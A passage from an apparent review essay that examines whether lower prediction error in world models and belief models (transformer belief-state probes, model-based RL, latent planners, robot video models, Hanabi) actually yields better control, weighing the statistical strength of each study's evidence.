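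In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether networks keep such distinctions. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol of hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states. For one three-state process, the exact beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64 activations to the beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on held-out data when it was fitted on only 20% of the histories. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

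A second process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This was true only when the activity of all layers was taken together. The last layer had largely dropped the distinctions not needed to predict the next symbol, so probing only that layer would have made the network's belief state look defective.

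In both processes, networks whose validation loss was closer to the theoretical optimum also had a lower belief-decoding error. Both quantities improve during training, so this does not show that, of two fully trained networks with nearly equal losses, the one with the lower loss has the more accurate belief state. By a theorem that Shai and colleagues cite, a recurrent network with the lowest possible next-token loss must hold everything from the past that helps to predict any part of the future. For transformers, which can access earlier positions, they treat the corresponding claim as a hypothesis that their results support.

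The theorem does not guarantee that the information is easy to read out. One researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues note that in large domains the belief would have more dimensions than the network's activity, so the network would have to drop something. None of these processes includes actions or rewards, so experiments on them cannot show whether the network would drop what a task needs. Dai and colleagues later used swaps between histories from hidden Markov models to establish that language models can use such a belief for prediction, though only in some settings.

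### Higher likelihood without higher reward

Experiments on the second question go back further in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of the world and plans with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between training a model to predict and using it to earn reward.

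The researchers collected 1,000 models of a cart that must balance a pole and 2,400 models of a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah. Each model received the full state and predicted the next one. They scored every model on three sets of data and compared its log-likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it. On expert trajectories, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, with a lot of scatter. On data that covered the whole state space, there was no clear trend. The models and their rewards were the same in both comparisons, so whether error predicted reward depended on which data the researchers used to measure the error.

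Likelihood could also be a poor guide to reward within a single training run. For probabilistic models of the cart trained on data from the whole state space, reward peaked and later declined, while validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data.

Lambert and colleagues took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Altering only the last layer, which has about 1% of the model's parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. Along an expert trajectory, the altered model led to nearly the same planned actions as the original, except at one moment, when a small nudge changed the outcome. Because the researchers deliberately searched for a bad model, their result proves that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.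 The scatter among the 1,000 models is better evidence on that question.

They tried to fix this by giving each training example less weight the farther it was from the expert's trajectory. The planner then learned the cart task from less data. But the method requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance, and training only on examples very close to that trajectory made the planner worse, because it could not recover from small deviations.

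Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe how an accurate model can be worse for control than a less accurate one. The accurate model may make a small mistake in a critical state, or an agent trained inside it may seek out the few states where the model is wrong. Large errors can be harmless if they are in states the policy never visits. They train the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return. This objective rewards the agent for task success and penalises it for transitions that the model generates more often than the real world does. When the world is random, the model that maximises this objective is optimistic and generates successful episodes more often than they really occur.

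### A planner's regret

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove which error does limit a planner's loss. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after the agent carries out plan u, and D̂(u) the distance the model predicts. The planner chooses the plan û with the lowest predicted distance, while the truly best plan is u*. If the prediction is never wrong by more than g for any candidate plan, then

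D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the planner chose û over u*. The loss from planning with the model is therefore at most 2g. For example, if two plans end 1 and 3 units from the goal, a model that predicts 2 for both is off by 1 each time, but the planner may pick the worse plan and end 2 units farther from the goal than it could have.

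Like the information-state bound, this one depends on the largest error, whereas a validation loss is an average over recorded data. A low average limits the model's error during planning only if the planner stays near those data. If the planner reaches every kind of state at most 20 times as often as the recordings do, the model's mean squared error on those states is at most 20 times its error on the recordings. If the planner reaches states that the recordings never contain, the error has no limit, because a model can predict every recorded transition perfectly and be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Planners are likely to reach such states because they search for plans with a low predicted cost, and a plan whose cost the model badly underestimates looks like the best one.

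Two of the paper's further claims are too strong. The first is that only underestimates matter. The paper's own inequality also contains the error on the best plan, and overestimating that plan's cost can make the planner choose a different one. The second is that the correlation between average error and success must tend to zero. This does not follow from the absence of a guarantee, because two quantities can be correlated without either bounding the other.

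The experiments used two simulated tasks, TwoRoom (navigating between two rooms) and PushT (pushing an object into place). Each model turned images into vectors and learned to predict the next vector, and a planner searched five steps ahead. Half the models trained on one-step error and half on the error of longer free-running predictions.

| Task | Training loss | Success in three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
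| PushT | One-step | 84%, 78%, 92% | 84.7% |
| PushT | Multi-step | 92%, 90%, 92% | 91.3% |
| TwoRoom | One-step | 90%, 86%, 88% | 88.0% |
| TwoRoom | Multi-step | 86%, 90%, 90% | 88.7% |

The three one-step PushT models had similar validation losses (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. The researchers' fidelity score, which measures how well predicted trajectories match real ones on states that the planner's candidate actions reach, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. In one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the checkpoint from one pass earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

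These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. If the correlations cover the twelve runs in the table, their conventional 95% intervals are about −0.56 to 0.59 for the loss and about 0.07 to 0.88 for the fidelity score. The runs also mix two tasks whose losses are not directly comparable. If each success rate came from 100 episodes, as in the paper's later comparison of four tasks, its standard error from sampling would be about 3.6 percentage points. Choosing a checkpoint by its measured success also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. You et al. acknowledge that three runs are too few and that one weak run accounts for part of the difference on PushT.

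They also tried selecting models by the fidelity score, which did no better than selecting them by success. That is a demanding comparison, because the score is meant to stand in for success. But they report it as a negative result, so the correlation of 0.62 has not yet led to a better way of choosing a model.

A study of small artificial systems isolates the mechanism more convincingly. In two nonlinear systems, the model's error on the data was almost the same, 0.63 and 0.64. In one, the agent's actions kept it within the region the data covered, and the planner lost nothing. In the other, the actions carried it outside, and the planner's average loss was 11.9. (The theoretical bound for that case was 564, so it too says little about how much a planner will actually lose.)

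Better training on recorded data still helped in some of the image-based tasks. Training the models so that the true state could be computed as a weighted sum of the predicted vector's entries raised average success by 1.2 to 7.8 percentage points on four tasks. The gain was largest where the original models had the most room for improvement.

### Good control with inaccurate rollouts

An agent can also control well with a model that predicts badly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* measures prediction quality with latent rollout consistency. This metric compares the latent vector a model reaches by predicting for several steps, given the actions but no new observations, with the vector it infers from the real observations. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

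Two of the three systems in the study, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn from reward and have their own policy and value networks. The third, LeWM, learns only to predict, and a planner uses its predictions afterwards. The table shows four of the results for swinging up a pole on a cart. In the second and fourth rows, the models saw a single image at each step and received the true velocities at the start.

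| System and input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, full state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and starting velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, full state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and starting velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether or not its predictions were still accurate after 30 steps. Its value and policy networks can make up for a poor model. To test this, the researchers removed those networks and planned with the frozen model alone. Versions with accurate rollouts kept their reward, while the image-based versions for the cart-pole and pendulum tasks lost most of theirs. Reward held up better on an arm-reaching task because the planner could solve it by looking only one step ahead.

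LeWM has no such networks, and its reward and consistency fell together when the researchers passed the true state through increasingly complicated nonlinear transformations that preserved all the information. In the fourth row, however, accurate predictions over 30 steps were not enough to swing up the pole, because the swing-up takes longer than that.

For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, consistency and reward had a rank correlation of −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. But this compares different tasks under one model, and some tasks are easier to predict or to earn reward in than others. So it does not show that improving the predictions on a given task would leave its reward unchanged.

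A controlled test used the true simulator as the planner's model and added noise to either the dynamics or the encoding of the state. Noise in the dynamics lowered both reward and consistency, although a decoder could still recover the state perfectly. When the dynamics were exact and the noise was in the encoding, reward could remain high even though consistency collapsed. We therefore can't tell from a low consistency score how much reward the planner will lose unless we know where the error arises.

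### Picture quality in robot models

Researchers can compare frame accuracy with usefulness for control in models that generate video of a robot's future. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) kept the training data and the prediction network fixed and changed only the encoder, which turns each image into the vectors that the network predicts. Two of the encoders in the table, VAE and Cosmos, were designed to reconstruct pixels. The other three, V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2, learned more abstract features of images or video.

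| Encoder | Frame similarity, small model | Frame similarity, large model | Policy success in the small model's video | Error in recovering one action, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.688 | 0.729 | 17% | 0.111 |
| Cosmos | 0.608 | 0.657 | 24% | 0.112 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.725 | 0.741 | 34% | 0.084 |
| Web-DINO | 0.722 | 0.729 | 21% | 0.090 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.713 | 0.730 | 33% | 0.082 |

Frame similarity is SSIM, a standard score for how closely a predicted frame matches the real one. In the action recovery measurement, a planner searched for the action whose predicted result best matched a real result.

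Among the small models, those with more accurate frames were mostly also more useful, and the abstract encoders were better on both counts. This pattern did not hold in the large models. The VAE caught up with Web-DINO and SigLIP 2 in frame similarity and had the best scores on several other measures of image and video quality, but its error in recovering actions was still higher than that of any abstract encoder. The gap in policy success narrowed, which Nilaksh and colleagues attribute to the better pictures, because the policy chooses its actions from them.

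The success rates were measured by having a robot policy act inside the generated video while two other AI models judged whether it succeeded. An accurate simulator should reproduce the policy's failures as well as its successes, so a higher success rate does not by itself show greater accuracy.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, avoid that difficulty by comparing the policy's success in the generated video with its success in the real world. They fine-tuned an image encoder to make its vectors easy to predict from one moment to the next, while a decoder could still reconstruct the image from them. This reduced the error in predicting the next vector by 33% to 80%. The resulting models' pixel and perceptual errors were 15% to 24% smaller on unfamiliar scenes and over long horizons, and the correlation between simulated and real success rose by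 up to 0.45. A change to the decoder accounts for part of these gains. Training the encoder's vectors to predict future pixels directly barely helped.

In their toy example, each observation has two useful numbers, which move according to the agent's actions, and 100 numbers of pure noise. An encoder trained to make its vectors predictable kept the two useful numbers and discarded the noise. With a reconstruction loss added, the encoder kept most of the observation as well, and its next-vector error was almost 50 times lower than that of an encoder trained on reconstruction alone. Predictability was a good guide to what to keep because only the useful numbers were predictable. Noise that drifted slowly, like the irrelevant random walk in the T-Maze, would have been partly predictable too.

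### Belief models in Hanabi

In most of these studies, the model predicts observations or its own vectors, but in Hanabi, where players must infer their own unseen cards from their partners' hints and moves, researchers have trained networks to predict the hidden state. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains a recurrent network to predict a player's hand from that player's history. The paper explains that in the two-player game, this hand is the only missing information needed to reconstruct a possible state of the game.

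The prediction is autoregressive over cards instead of time. The network gives a probability for the first card, then for the second given the first, and so on. This keeps the cards in a sampled hand consistent with each other. Suppose a player knows that one of two cards is the deck's only red 5, with equal odds. Predicting the cards independently would make half of the sampled hands impossible, with either two red 5s or none. As with a probe, the amount by which the model's expected log loss exceeds the exact belief's is an upper bound on how much information about the hand its memory has lost.

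*Learned Belief Search* (2021) improves play by sampling possible hands from a learned belief at each decision and searching for the move with the best results across them. In the two-player game, its results ranged from 55% of the improvement that search with the exact belief provides, using 35.8 times less computation, to 91%, using 4.6 times less. An approximate belief was good enough for most of the gain. The shortfall does not measure belief error alone, because the range also reflects different compromises between search quality and speed. The method also worked in versions with hands of six and seven cards, where computing the exact belief would take too much computation.

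A better search method can matter more than a better belief, and an exact belief doesn't guarantee the stronger player. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), a search method that drew 10,000 hands from a learned belief played as well as or better than established methods that used exact beliefs. It took about two seconds per decision, roughly a hundredth of the time the slowest of them took. The learned-belief and exact-belief methods started from policies trained with different algorithms, so the result doesn't show that belief accuracy is unimportant.

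A belief model in Hanabi can also become wrong without any change in its weights, because what a hint reveals depends on how the partner chooses hints. A model trained on one policy's games may therefore be inaccurate on another's. *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training the belief model further during play, after the players have settled on an action or policy. This made it possible to search over beliefs shared by both players in large versions of the game, where there are too many possible situations to list. A low log loss on the original policy's games would not have shown whether the model was accurate enough for this search.

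These models are separate from the playing agent's memory. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which still uses this design, the playing network has its own recurrent memory and about 5.9 million parameters, and the belief network has about 7 million more. *Learned Belief Search* describes the playing network as using beliefs only implicitly. The belief network's log loss does not measure whether the playing network has inferred its cards.

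### When lower error is a good guide

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models predict. Hanabi belief models predict the cards the player needs to know, so a lower loss directly means a better belief about those cards. Frame prediction rewards knowledge of an object only if the object will change later frames, and picture quality can improve without any gain in information about actions.

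Where the experimenter measures the error matters as much. With the same models, Lambert and colleagues found a trend when they measured error on expert trajectories but none when they measured it across the whole state space. The error is hardest to measure on the states an agent will visit when the agent is a planner, because a planner chooses actions partly on the basis of the model's mistakes. A policy that reads a memory keeps receiving real observations, so it is less vulnerable to the errors that planners exploit. But if its behaviour changes during training, it can still reach histories that the recorded episodes do not cover.

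Prediction error also indicates reward more reliably when no other part of the agent can compensate for it. LeWM's planner depended on accurate rollouts, whereas TD-MPC2's value and policy networks compensated for inaccurate ones. A recurrent policy can similarly succeed with a poor prediction head, because the policy takes the memory as input, not the head's output.

Finally, the difference in prediction error has to be large enough to indicate a difference in beliefs or control. In both processes that Shai and colleagues studied, the belief was better in a network near the theoretical optimum than in one from early in training. Among the three PushT models, the highest loss was only about 16% above the lowest, and the order of the losses did not predict success. The optimum is usually unknown, so the experimenter usually cannot tell whether a small difference in error is a large part of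 what remains to be learned.

In the T-Maze, the average error on the next observation fails most of these conditions. The log loss in predicting the reward for a given turn is a much better measure, provided it is scored only at the junction and both turns are tried equally often after each sign. With an ideal prediction head, this loss is zero if the memory still holds the sign's direction and one bit if it doesn't.
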